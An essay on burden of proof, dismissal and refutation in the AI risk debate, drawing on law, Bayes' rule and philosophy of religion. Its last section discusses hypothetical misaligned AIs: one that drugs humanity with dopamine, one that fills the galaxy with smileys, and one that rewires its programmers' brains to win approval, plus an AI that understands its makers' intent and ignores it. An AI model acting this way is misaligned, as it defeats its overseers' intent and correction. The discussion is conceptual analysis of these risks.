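# Burden of Proof in the AI Risk Debate: When a Vague Claim May Be Dismissed and When It Must Be Refuted

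## What is a burden of proof, and how does dismissing a claim differ from refuting it?

A burden of proof is the duty of one party in a dispute to support its claim. If that party doesn't support the claim, the others need not accept it. Lawyers have developed the idea in the most detail, but people also appeal to it in science, philosophy and everyday arguments. It comes up often in the debate over AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

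In a typical exchange, an advocate, someone who thinks the risk is serious enough to act on, tells a sceptic that AI could end humanity within a few decades. The sceptic says the advocate must prove it, because the claim is wild. The advocate replies that the sceptic must prove AI is safe, because the sceptic is the one who wants to build it.

The disputed claim is roughly that companies may build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), that it could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Neither speaker has yet given a reason to think this likely or unlikely, and they disagree about who loses the argument if nobody can give one.

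### Burdens, standards and presumptions in court

Lawyers define the term similarly. *What is burden of proof?*, from the New York Courts, quotes a definition from *Black's Law Dictionary* that covers both a party's duty to prove a disputed charge and the rule for who loses when there is no evidence or the answer is too difficult to find.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence or argument. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince to a set standard, and the party that bears it loses if the matter stays undecided. The outcome of a U.S. Supreme Court case, *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), depended on the difference. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. An administrative judge found the evidence on each side equally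 strong and decided for him under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, by which claimants won ties. The Court struck the rule down. It held that Congress had placed the "burden of proof" on whoever seeks an order and that the phrase meant the burden of persuasion, so a claimant loses if the evidence is tied.

The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different people. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, describe a woman who shoots a robber in her house. The prosecution proves that she killed him intentionally. She must then produce some evidence of self-defence, or the court will not consider it. Once she has, the prosecution must persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence. If it remains unclear whether the robber was threatening her with a gun or running away, she is acquitted. In their civil example, a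 doctor must persuade the court that she was not negligent, and she loses if it remains unclear whether she followed the medical guidelines.

A standard of proof sets how strong the support for a claim must be. In American civil cases the usual standard is "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. This standard lets the parties share the risk of error about equally, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Judges require "clear and convincing" evidence in rarer cases, such as when the government wants to take away someone's citizenship or parental rights. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

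The choice of a standard of proof can decide a case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy whom a New York judge had found to have stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The Supreme Court reversed the finding because the boy faced up to six years' confinement on evidence that could not have convicted an adult.

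A presumption is the position that stands until someone meets the burden of overturning it. The best-known example is the presumption of innocence, which a juror can honour while suspecting that most defendants are guilty. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, quoted in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster 2013), argued more generally that a presumption need not be probable, only already in place. He compared the party that holds one to a garrison that is safe inside its fort but at risk if it marches out to fight in the open. Both sides in a long argument therefore have reason to want the presumption.

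### Who bears the burden outside court

No statute assigns the burden of proof in a debate about AI, but the term also has a broad everyday sense, which Bodlović (2020) describes as a party's obligation to support its position once an opponent challenges it. This definition doesn't specify how much support the party must give, or whether the challenger has any obligation too.

In *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) argue that the burden of proof falls on the side whose position is less plausible given what is already known. They reject the popular rule that it falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "AI will stay under control" and "AI will not escape control" are the same forecast. Sometimes the burden clearly falls on the person denying a claim.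 Historians no longer have to prove again that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps, and anyone who denies it has to explain away the record. The burden can also move. Early on, climate scientists had to make the case that humans were warming the planet. Once they had made it, the burden passed to those who doubt it.

Aijaz and colleagues add a distinction between having to possess evidence for a view and having to present it. A guest who gives her name at a party has excellent evidence for it, but nobody may reasonably ask to see it. When people only want the truth, the duty to possess evidence falls equally on both sides, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. The duty to present evidence often falls more heavily on one side, since time is short and some replies are more useful than others.

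### Two arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. Tuzet (2015) illustrates both forms with silicone breast implants. One argument concludes that they are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe, and the other concludes that they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. In the AI debate, the two forms become "nobody has shown that we can control superintelligence, so it will destroy us" and "nobody has shown that it will destroy us, so it won't". If both forms were sound, every claim that had been neither proved nor disproved would be both true and false.

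People often reason well from missing evidence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that some such arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Their strength depends on whether the evidence would have turned up by now if the claim were true. Pigliucci and Boudry contrast two cases. Fossils form rarely, so biologists should expect gaps in the fossil record even if evolution is true, and the gaps count for little against it. Frequent visits by alien spacecraft should have left debris or sharp photographs, but decades of reported sightings have produced only blurry ones, which counts heavily against the claim that such visits happen. Similarly, how much weight to give "there is no evidence of catastrophe" or "there is no evidence of safety" depends on how well people have searched for that evidence.

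### Dismissing and refuting

A person can suspend judgement about a claim instead of believing or disbelieving it. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of a man who needs to use someone else's ladder to clean the gutters. He should not climb it without good evidence that it is safe, but he need not believe it is unsafe, because he may simply not know. A verdict of "not guilty" similarly means that the prosecution failed to prove guilt, not that the defendant is innocent.

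Saying "I am not convinced" requires less evidence than saying "you are wrong", because someone who disbelieves a claim believes it is false and needs evidence for that. A sceptic who says only that the advocates have not made their case has much less to prove than one who says that AI will not cause a catastrophe. Sceptics sometimes defend the first position and then draw conclusions that depend on the second. Advocates can make a similar mistake by moving from "you cannot rule it out" to "it will probably happen".

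Refuting a claim means showing that it is false or that the argument for it fails. The second result is weaker, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A critic who shows that one argument for AI catastrophe fails has refuted that argument but not the others. Dismissing a claim means setting it aside without showing that it is false.

Dismissing a claim can be a mistake. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium, *H. pylori*, causes stomach ulcers. Specialists held to the rule "no acid, no ulcer" and dismissed the idea. A double-blind trial in 1988 compared antibiotics with the standard treatment and demonstrated the bacterium's role, but the U.S. National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default therapy until 1994. The philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury, quoted in teaching material on the online course platform FutureLearn,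 blame the specialists for "placing too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory". The example is a fair warning, but people retell it because the outsiders turned out to be right, and nobody keeps a comparable record of the medical theories that specialists were right to dismiss without a hearing.

Dismissing a claim can also mean at least three things. A person may give the claim a low probability, stop looking into it, or leave it out of her decisions. Suppose a neighbour tells a woman that the water company may cut off the supply tomorrow. She has heard such rumours before and puts the chance at one in twenty. The company's phone line has an hour's wait, so she does not check. But she fills two jugs before bed, because it takes only a minute. She has dismissed the rumour in the first two senses but not the third.

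The pattern changes with the details. If she is leaving tonight for a week, she can think a cut-off quite likely and still give it no more thought and do nothing about it. If she runs a small laundry from home, the same one-in-twenty chance may be worth the hour on the phone. What to believe, what deserves attention and what to do are separate questions, so answering one does not answer the others.

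Nobody can examine every startling claim, so it is reasonable, as Aijaz and colleagues argue, to ask whoever makes one to explain why it merits attention. A claim needs less support to merit examination than to merit belief. A person with an outlandish story may only need to explain that it came from an expert or a government leak. After that, anyone who dismisses the story also has a burden to meet.

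### Vague, unfalsifiable, poorly supported

A claim can be vague, unfalsifiable or baseless without having the other two faults, though people who dismiss a claim often call it all three at once.

A vague claim can be read in several ways, which differ in the prediction made or the premise disputed. "AI will go badly" might mean lost jobs or human extinction, and evidence for one reading may not support the other. The remedy is to ask which reading the speaker means.

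An unfalsifiable claim is one that no possible observation could contradict, and it can be quite precise. The standard example is Bertrand Russell's undetectable teapot orbiting the sun. Aijaz and colleagues mention the theory that the Crimean War was faked. Everyone understands the theory, but its defenders can say that any document cited against it was faked too. Clarifying the theory won't help, but one can ask why anybody should have believed it to begin with.

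A poorly supported claim can be both clear and testable. If a chemist announces cold fusion in a jar, other laboratories know exactly what to look for and can check. Until they do, or until the chemist shows good data, the claim lacks only evidence. Anyone who calls such a claim unfalsifiable has misdescribed it and has probably missed the chance to test it.

### Bayes' rule, and a complaint about burdens

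Probability theory offers a way to say much of this without the word "burden". Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence express the prior, the probability given to a claim before one considers the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

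P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The strength of an argument from ignorance depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim were true. Suppose a couple is thinking of buying a house, and the husband thinks there is a 20% chance it has termites. An inspector looks and finds none. If inspectors find termites 80% of the time when a house has them, and never report any when it doesn't, a clean report has a probability of 0.2 if there are termites and 1 if there are none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/5, and the husband's odds fall from 1:4 to 1:20, a probability of about 5%. If the inspector had only glanced in from the doorway, with a 5% chance of spotting any termites that were there, the ratio would have been 0.95 and the husband's probability would have fallen only to about 19%.

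The wife began at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, because she has heard that most houses in the street have termites. The same thorough report lowers her odds to 4 to 5, about 44%. If the husband now says "prove there are termites" and she says "prove there aren't", they won't settle their disagreement, which is about how common termites are in the street and not about how reliable the inspector is.

Bayesians object that "the burden is on you" often means "my prior for your claim is low", with the reasons left out, and lets the speaker act as though there were nothing further to discuss. It would be better to state the prior and defend it. In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) make the related point that a court must reach a decision, whereas people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief, which requires no threshold. *Burdens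 Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that the legal tools remain a useful model for everyday argument, provided one keeps the differences in mind.

The complaint is largely right about belief, but replacing burdens of proof with priors does not settle the dispute. A ufologist can assign a high prior to alien visits and claim to be as rational as anyone else. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that priors should rest on shared background knowledge, which in practice means the agreement of relevant experts. That standard works for alien visits, but it works less well where the experts are divided or the parties cannot agree on who the experts are.

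A burden of proof can also depend on things other than priors. The stakes can affect how much support a person should want before acting, which is why Pigliucci and Boudry separate "prudential" burdens from "evidential" ones. Access to the facts also matters. Taxpayers have the receipts, and Aijaz and colleagues observe that tax authorities ask them to document their income without first assuming that they are probably lying.

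## What do religion and science teach about claims that cannot be disproved?

Several comparisons that people now use in the AI debate come from philosophers of religion, who were arguing about burdens of proof long before anyone worried about AI. Their dispute is about claims that nobody can disprove. Some believers think the impossibility of disproof counts in a claim's favour, while some unbelievers think it is a reason to dismiss the claim.

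### Russell's teapot and Hitchens's razor

The most famous example comes from *Is There a God?* (Russell, 1952), an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned from the philosopher Bertrand Russell but never printed.

Russell complained that many orthodox people talk as though sceptics had to disprove religious dogmas. He imagined claiming that a china teapot was orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for even the most powerful telescopes to show. Nobody could prove him wrong, but if he said that nobody should therefore doubt him, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He added that if ancient books mentioned the teapot and schools taught children about it, anyone who doubted it would seem eccentric.

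The example shows that people need not believe a claim just because they can't disprove it, or because it is old and popular. It does not show that there is no God, and Russell did not use it that way in 1952. He did not think anyone could disprove the view that God exists without being all-powerful, but he saw "no positive reason in its favour".

Russell also brings up the teapot late in the article, after he has replied to the main arguments for God. One is that everything has a cause, so there must be a First Cause. He compares this argument to the story of a thinker who said that the earth rests on an elephant and the elephant on a tortoise, and who changed the subject when someone asked about the tortoise.

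In 1958 Russell made a stronger claim. He wrote that he was strictly an agnostic but for practical purposes an atheist, because he thought the Christian God as unlikely as the teapot, which nobody thinks likely enough to take into account in practice. That is a judgement of probability, and it needs more support than the 1952 passage provides.

The journalist Christopher Hitchens made a similar point in *God Is Not Great* (2007): "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." This rule, now called Hitchens's razor, is a sensible guide to who should give evidence first, but anyone who declares the claim false has made an assertion too. Michael Antony argues in Philosophy Now's *Where's The Evidence?* (2010) that the demand for evidence applies to atheism as much as to religion, and that atheists cannot escape it by saying that nobody can prove a negative. People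 often prove ordinary negatives, for example by looking into a cot to establish that there is no baby in it.

The theologian Randal Rauser objects that people usually apply the razor to positions that have at least some evidence behind them, and that the conversation stops if both sides use it. His first objection seems right. The razor applies only to assertions made without evidence, and a person has to examine an assertion to find out whether it has evidence behind it.

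### The gardener and the dragon

Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle with flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody, so the first suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener is also intangible, has no scent and makes no sound. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

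The philosopher Antony Flew developed this parable from a tale by John Wisdom and published it in *Theology & Falsification*, which appeared in an Oxford student journal in 1950. He used it to make a point about meaning. Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so whatever would count against an assertion is part of what it means. A speaker who lets nothing count against his statement has denied nothing and therefore asserted nothing. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". His serious example was a child dying of throat cancer. Told that God loves us as a father loves his children, people may ask why God does not help, and believers may answer that God's love is "inscrutable". Flew asked what would have to happen before believers gave up the claim.

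Russell's claim that a teapot orbits the sun is testable in principle, unlike the believer's final claim about the gardener. Everyone understands what it would mean for a teapot to orbit the sun, and a spacecraft that flew close enough would detect it. The claim is unfalsifiable only in practice, because people cannot actually run any test that would settle it. The claim about the gardener was also testable at first, but the believer removed the testable parts one at a time.

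The symposium *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971) includes two replies to Flew. In one, R. M. Hare describes a lunatic who is convinced that all dons (university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to kindly dons, but he attributes their kindness to cunning. By Flew's test the lunatic asserts nothing, yet he and his friends plainly disagree, and it matters a good deal who is right. Hare calls such a basic outlook a "blik" and points out that sane people have bliks too, such as a driver's trust that the steering will not fail. As Basil Mitchell notes in the same symposium, nobody can have reasons for a blik, so Hare cannot easily explain why the lunatic's is worse.

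Mitchell's own example is a partisan in an occupied country who spends a night talking with a Stranger and comes away convinced that the man secretly leads the resistance. Later the partisan sometimes sees the Stranger helping his friends and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing them over to the enemy. He admits that the arrests count against his belief, but he doesn't treat them as decisive and goes on trusting the Stranger. Mitchell thinks this trust can be reasonable, though he says nobody can settle in advance how long it will remain reasonable.

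Bayes' rule clarifies the partisan's position. Suppose he leaves the first meeting thinking the odds are 20 to 1 that the Stranger is loyal, and suppose each sighting in police uniform is twice as likely if the Stranger is a traitor. After one sighting the odds are 10 to 1, and he has good reason to keep trusting him. After five they are 20 to 32, or about a 38% chance that the Stranger is loyal. If the partisan has seen nothing in the Stranger's favour by then and still says 20 to 1, he is no longer weighing the evidence, even if he says it troubles him.

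In *The Dragon In My Garage*, the astronomer Sagan (1997) tells a story much like Flew's. A man says he has a fire-breathing dragon, but whenever a visitor proposes a test, he explains that the dragon is invisible, or floats, or breathes heatless fire. Sagan's verdict is milder than Flew's, as he suggests putting the claim on hold as "not proved". He adds that if footprints appeared in flour on the garage floor as the visitor watched, she would have to admit that something was there.

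He then imagines that several people who don't know each other all report dragons, but the footprints never appear while a sceptic is looking. He would still tentatively reject their claims, but he would also wonder why so many apparently sane people believed in dragons. A sceptic can investigate that question even if there are no dragons.

### The presumption of atheism

In *The Presumption of Atheism*, Flew (1972) proposed as a rule of procedure that debate about God should start from negative atheism, his term for merely lacking a belief in God. The theist must first explain what "God" means and show that the idea is coherent, and then give sufficient reason, though not necessarily a watertight proof, to think that such a being exists. People can more or less skip the first step with the Loch Ness Monster, because everyone has a fair idea of what they are looking for.

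Flew modelled his presumption of atheism on the presumption of innocence. A theist who accepts it concedes nothing, just as a prosecutor concedes nothing by accepting the presumption of innocence at the start of a trial. Flew thought that Thomas Aquinas had taken much the same approach in the thirteenth century. Aquinas raised the objection that natural causes and human choices already explain everything we observe, and offered his five proofs of God partly to overcome it. In 2004 Flew announced that he now believed in a designer of the universe, but said that he still stood by the presumption of atheism. The two positions were consistent, because evidence can overcome a presumption without showing that it was the wrong starting point.

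Flew accepts that where a debate should start depends on what people want. For example, anyone who thinks it worse to acquit the guilty than to convict the innocent should presume guilt. In the debate about God, he takes the aim to be knowledge, and since knowledge requires grounds, nobody should claim to know that God exists until someone has supplied them. But the same reasoning applies to the claim that God does not exist, so it supports starting with no opinion. Calling that "atheism" is misleading because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism*, philosophers usually use the word for the claim that there is no God.

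*Rethinking the presumption of atheism* (2018) concludes that Flew's arguments fail, including his comparison with the presumption of innocence. Courts presume innocence largely because they regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, but someone who only wants the truth about God doesn't regard either mistake as worse than the other.

### Is God like a teapot?

Atheists who use the teapot to argue that there is no God need a longer argument than the one Russell gave in 1952. It might go like this:

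1. Nobody can disprove the teapot, and nobody has any evidence for it.
2. Sensible people believe that there is no teapot. They do not merely suspend judgement.
3. Nobody can disprove God, and nobody has any evidence for God.
4. So sensible people should believe that there is no God.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues that the teapot is a fine piece of rhetoric, but that its logical form is unclear and the argument is far from cogent once spelled out. In the version above, the conclusion follows only if people disbelieve in the teapot *because* nobody has any evidence for it, and they may have some other reason.

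According to a comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2012), van Inwagen's reason is that the teapot's prior probability is "essentially zero" and God's is not. The commenter replies that disputes about priors are hard to settle, and that philosophers have long questioned whether the concept of God is coherent, which nobody has done with the teapot. Another commenter objects that Russell never made the argument van Inwagen attacks. That is true of Russell's 1952 article, though his 1958 remark comes closer to making that argument.

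In the interview *Is Atheism Irrational?* (Gutting, 2014), Alvin Plantinga argues that people disbelieve in Russell's teapot because there is plenty of evidence against it. As far as anyone knows, a teapot could be orbiting the sun only if some country had launched it. No country that can do this is frivolous enough to try, and an attempt would have been widely reported. Plantinga's example of a claim with no evidence either way is that the number of stars is even. Nobody concludes from the lack of evidence that the number is odd. He thinks that if the arguments for God fail, agnosticism is the most that could follow.

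His remark about frivolity looks weaker now, since SpaceX launched a sports car into orbit around the sun in 2018. But the launch was indeed widely reported. His case would have been even stronger when Russell was writing, five years before anyone had put a satellite into orbit.

Atheists can reply that the claim that the number of stars is even is a special case, because its only rival, "odd", is equally likely. Nobody has specific evidence against the claim that the Milky Way contains exactly 200,000,000,003 stars, yet anyone would bet heavily against it. A claim that picks out one possibility among a great many has a low prior probability, and people may disbelieve it without further evidence. An atheist may say the same of the claim that a particular religion's God exists. Theists tend to answer that the existence of a single perfect being is a simple hypothesis, not an arbitrary pick.

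Plantinga would in any case reject the third step of the argument. He thinks there are a couple of dozen good arguments for God, including that the physical constants seem finely tuned for life, and that belief in God can also rest directly on religious experience. He grants that the world's suffering is evidence against God. If he is right that there is evidence on both sides, people should weigh it, and comparing God to a teapot does not help them do so.

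Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, objects that two people who disagree about Russell's teapot can agree about everything else in the universe. A theist and an atheist cannot, because the theist offers God as the explanation for why the universe exists and is the way it is. The atheist has to hold that something else explains this, or that nothing does. Similarly, a detective who thinks the butler didn't do it still has a death to explain.

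However, someone can show that the butler had an alibi without knowing who the murderer is, and atheists can similarly reply that a person can find an explanation poor without having a better one. Russell's tortoise suggests one reason to find God a poor explanation for the universe, since people can also ask what explains God. And someone who merely lacks a belief in God has taken no view about why the universe exists. Garvey's objection is a good one against atheists who say that there is no God and think they owe no account of anything else.

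### Einstein, Freud and the swans

In Vienna in 1919, the philosopher of science Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. To Popper, the case did not seem to fit this theory. Adler immediately used the theory to explain it, though he had never seen the child, and said his "thousandfold experience" made him sure. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

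Popper later imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, which means redirecting an instinct to a higher purpose. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain, and he came to see this as a weakness.

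Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), twice the figure that Newton's physics gives. British astronomers tested this by photographing the stars around the sun during an eclipse in May 1919. Finding no bending would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.

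His idea depends on an asymmetry in logic. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. Flew quotes Francis Bacon's old slogan that the negative instance has the greater force. Europeans had seen only white swans until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Australia in 1697. The asymmetry is reversed for the claim "a non-white swan exists". One black swan proves it, but no search can refute it, because there might always be one somewhere else.

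A claim may be impossible to disprove simply because it says that something exists without saying where or when. Such a claim may still be very easy to prove if it is true. Adding a place and a time often makes it falsifiable. For example, anyone can check whether there is a black swan on the village pond this morning.

Popper thought that unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and even true, whereas Flew suspected that some religious ones were meaningless. The theory that matter consists of atoms began as untestable speculation in ancient Greece and became testable much later. Calling a claim unscientific in Popper's sense therefore does not show that it is improbable.

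The main objection to Popper is that scientists never test a theory by itself. This is called the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A theory yields a prediction only together with background assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, either the theory or one of the assumptions is false, and logic alone doesn't settle which. Astronomers faced this problem even in the 1919 test, when one of the telescopes in Brazil measured a bending of only about 0.9 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian figure. They decided that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror, and they set the result aside.

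Such decisions can be reasonable. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. They kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune very near the predicted spot. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made that prediction, later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan and didn't find it. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) uses this as an example of a failed search that gives reason to conclude that nothing is there. Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 without an extra planet.

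Astronomers were right to try both rescues, even though only one worked, because each gave them somewhere new to point a telescope. But each change the believer in the gardener made to his claim left the explorers with fewer ways to test it. Popper answered the objection along similar lines, saying that scientists may protect a theory with a new assumption provided that the assumption makes the theory easier to test.

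### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A clean termite report is evidence that a house has no termites, and it is stronger evidence if the inspector was thorough. Downey argues in *Absence of Evidence*, on the same Bayesian grounds, that absence of evidence is very often evidence of absence.

Let p be the probability of the claim before the search, and let d be the chance that the search would detect the thing if it were there. If the search never gives false alarms, then:

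probability after finding nothing = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose someone tells a woman that there may be an elephant in her dining room, and she gives this a probability of 50%. She looks in and sees no elephant. If one were there, she would see it 99% of the time, so the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.01) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.99), or about 1%.

For the teapot, d is almost zero. Suppose there is one chance in a million that astronomers would have noticed it by now. Someone who began at 50% should now be at 49.999975%, and someone who began at one in a billion should still be at about one in a billion. Both estimates depend almost entirely on the prior. People are right to be confident that there is no teapot, but their confidence comes from what they know about teapots and rockets.

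It is harder to say what follows when people have looked for a good *argument* and not found one. Eva and Hartmann give the example of someone who leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous, and they note that standard Bayesian theory has no agreed way of handling such reasoning. It may help to estimate the chance that someone would have found a good argument by now if the claim were true. Fire investigators look into house fires, so if fans often started them, somebody would probably have said so. People also disagree about this chance when the claim is that God exists, since some theists think God would not make the matter obvious.

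### When a teapot comparison is fair

It is fair to compare a hard-to-disprove claim to Russell's teapot only if the claim also shares the features that make it reasonable to disbelieve in the teapot. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle, now called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to go missing in certain radioactive decays. He worried that nobody would ever detect it, and nobody did until 1956. A physicist who dismissed the particle as a teapot would have been wrong, and would still have had to explain the missing energy.

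Before making the comparison, one should check whether anything would be left unexplained if the claim were false, and whether any argument for it has survived examination. The second check requires that somebody has examined the arguments, as Russell did. One should also be able to say why the claim was unlikely to begin with, giving reasons that its defenders can check, as Plantinga did for the teapot. "It sounds absurd" is not such a reason. Another comment on exapologist notes that people find an idea more plausible the more often they hear it, even if it is false, so an idea may sound absurd only because it is new.

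The reason nobody can test a claim also matters. The man who claims to have a dragon invents a new property whenever a visitor suggests a test. A geologist who says that a volcano will probably erupt within 500 years cannot prove it now either, but she is not avoiding a test, and she can say which measurements would change her mind. People who liken AI risk arguments to theology are in effect accusing the advocates of behaving like the man with the dragon.

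Even a fair comparison with Russell's teapot shows only that a claim deserves little belief. Russell could add that people can ignore the teapot in practice, because its existence would make no difference to them. But some improbable claims would matter if true, as God's existence certainly would in Pascal's wager.

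## Must a vague technical objection to AI risk be refuted before it is set aside?

People who warn about AI risk may also dismiss a sceptic's technical argument that AI would not turn against people, saying it is too confused or vague to deserve a reply. Richard Loosemore, who worked on AI at Wells College in New York State, got roughly that answer, though he himself had said that the scenarios they warn about could be dismissed.

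### The Maverick Nanny

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that scenarios of this kind are so incoherent that they "can be dismissed as extremely implausible". His argument runs roughly as follows:

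1. An AI can threaten humanity only if it is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. An AI that intelligent would know that its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut some searches short.
3. The Nanny's programmers would object that they never meant the drip, and that a design error had produced the plan.
4. The Nanny would carry on only if it replied "I don't care", which means treating its conclusion as certain while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong.
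5. No coherent superintelligence could tolerate that contradiction, so there will be no Maverick Nanny.

He called the attitude in step 4 the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought people found it believable only because they pictured an AI that reasons by rigid logic from an explicitly written goal, and nobody had built such a system with anything like human abilities. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. He thought human minds work this way, which gave the design about seven billion existing examples, while the logical design had none. He also said that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its own contradiction and rebuild itself to be safer. In a version on the forum LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he wrote more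 cautiously that the result would be "(probably) safer".

The argument is detailed, but it is vague about how much it shows. It might show only that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, or also that it would act on that understanding, or even that an AI with bad goals would correct those goals. If only the first is true, the danger remains, since an AI that understands people very well may be better at outwitting them.

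### Knowing what people meant, and not caring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had a similar argument earlier with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that programmers train to value smiling faces and that, once powerful enough, fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. Hibbard objected that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

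Yudkowsky answered that people who find this obvious are imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code and overrules it when the programmers make a mistake. No such ghost exists, and the code determines what the AI does. An AI could understand perfectly well that its makers wanted happy people, but that understanding would affect its behaviour only if something in its design made it do so.

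Loosemore replied that the design could include code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that programmers can get the checking code wrong too. For example, an AI that aims to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approve. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to consult its programmers would rewire their brains before asking them. That is a fair answer to the example, but it assumes that the programmers wrote the rule about asking first correctly, which is what the dispute is about.

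The best reply to him came from LessWrong commenters, who separated doubt about one's reasoning from doubt about one's goals. A sensible AI will hold its beliefs tentatively because they can be false, but a goal isn't a claim about anything, so an AI that knows it makes mistakes need not conclude that its goal is one of them. Similarly, people can learn that their desires arose because those desires helped their ancestors leave descendants, and they still use contraception.

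This reply refutes step 4. The Nanny can say "I don't care" without contradicting itself, because it can accept everything the programmers tell it about their intentions and still want to maximise pleasure as its code defines it. So the scenario is coherent, but it may not be likely. Designers would presumably try to build an AI that cares what they meant, and the reply does not show that they would fail.

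Another commenter, responding to Loosemore's essay on LessWrong, called the drip and the smileys "merely illustrative". Engineers can probably guard against any one of them, but a goal can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list in advance. This is reasonable, but it makes the advocates' claim harder to refute, because a sceptic then needs an argument about AI in general, which Loosemore was at least trying to give.

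### Did he define the danger away?

Some critics accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. In the standard example, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, and when shown one who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman would. The critics said that Loosemore had similarly, and quietly, redefined "superintelligence" as something too clever to put people on a drip.

Loosemore answered with an analogy. If someone says that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, a listener who replies that no sea slug could do that is not playing with definitions, because a slug's mouth is too soft to get through bone and the animal is too small to wrap itself around a leg. Loosemore said that he too had independent grounds, because anyone who works out what the Nanny would have to be like finds that it could not handle context at all.

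He is right that the charge of redefinition fails when someone has independent grounds. Biologists have such grounds for sea slugs because they have examined them, but in 2014 nobody had examined a superintelligence. His main ground was the contradiction in step 4, which disappears once we separate beliefs from goals.

### "Dismissed without being addressed"

Yudkowsky responded to Loosemore's paper by calling him an idiot. Other LessWrong members heavily downvoted the comment, and one prominent member later wrote a long post saying that Loosemore had an important point. Years afterwards, two commenters argued about whether the community punishes its critics. One of them defended Loosemore and said the question was whether his argument was so bad that it could be "dismissed without being addressed".

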